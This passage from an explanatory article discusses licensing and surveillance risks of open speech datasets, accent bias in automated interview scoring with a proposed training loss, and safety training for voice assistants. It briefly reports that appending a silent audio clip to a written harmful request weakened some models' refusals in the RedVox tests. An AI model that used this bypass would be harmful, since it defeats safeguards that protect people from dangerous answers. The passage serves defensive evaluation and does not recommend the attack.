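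Licences and ownership offer limited protection against this. Olufemi and colleagues released most of their models under CC-BY, with guidelines that forbid surveillance and voice cloning without consent, but they probably couldn't enforce those guidelines against a police force. WAXAL's partners own their recordings, but once they release them under an open licence, they can't withdraw permission from people who already have a copy.

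Since October 2025, developers have needed a Mozilla Data Collective account, and have had to accept the platform's terms, to download Common Voice, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The datasheets prohibit identifying speakers or re-sharing the files. The recordings are still CC0, so these restrictions probably bind only people who accepted the terms.

Mozilla Data Collective also lets other organizations upload speech, keep ownership and decide who may use it. They can choose an open licence or a customized one, such as the Nwulite Obodo licence. More than 190 organizations were sharing over 600 datasets this way, according to a Mozilla Foundation press release.

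Which arrangement is right depends on the language. Hindi already has plenty of recordings, so another open dataset adds little risk of surveillance and could help many developers. For a language with a few thousand speakers, a new dataset may make automated monitoring possible, and the speakers are easier to identify. The community should be able to refuse, or to let a health service use the recordings but not a police force. It needs to make that choice before the release, which is very hard to reverse.

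### Why transcripts don't fix scores or safety

All of these collections mainly teach a model to recognize which words a person said. That would help an interview system that transcribes a candidate's words incorrectly. It wouldn't necessarily help the candidates in the University of Washington experiment, because the models there transcribed them well and still gave some accents lower scores for the same words.

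Fixing the scores would take recordings of the same answers in different accents, with scores from several trained examiners. A developer could then train the model to match the examiners and to give both versions the same content score, for example by minimizing

(s(x) − h)² + λ(s(x) − s(x′))².

Here s(x) is the model's content score for a recording, h is the examiners' score, x′ is the same answer in another accent, and λ sets how heavily a difference between the model's scores for the two recordings counts. The examiners should score the content from a transcript, so that their reactions to an accent don't become part of the training data. This method suits content scores, but not pronunciation scores in a language exam.

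Reducing unsafe answers takes a different kind of data. A model has to be trained on harmful spoken requests paired with good responses, in each language and from a range of speakers. It also needs harmless requests that sound similar, or it may learn to refuse too much. Written examples aren't a full substitute, since adding a silent audio clip to a written request weakened some models' refusals in the RedVox tests.

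Better transcription would still help when a model answers badly only because it misunderstood the speaker. But fine-tuning on transcripts might make a model forget some of the refusals it has learned, just as it can forget a language. Developers who improve a voice assistant's transcription should therefore repeat the safety tests in every language it supports, even if the change was not meant to affect its answers.
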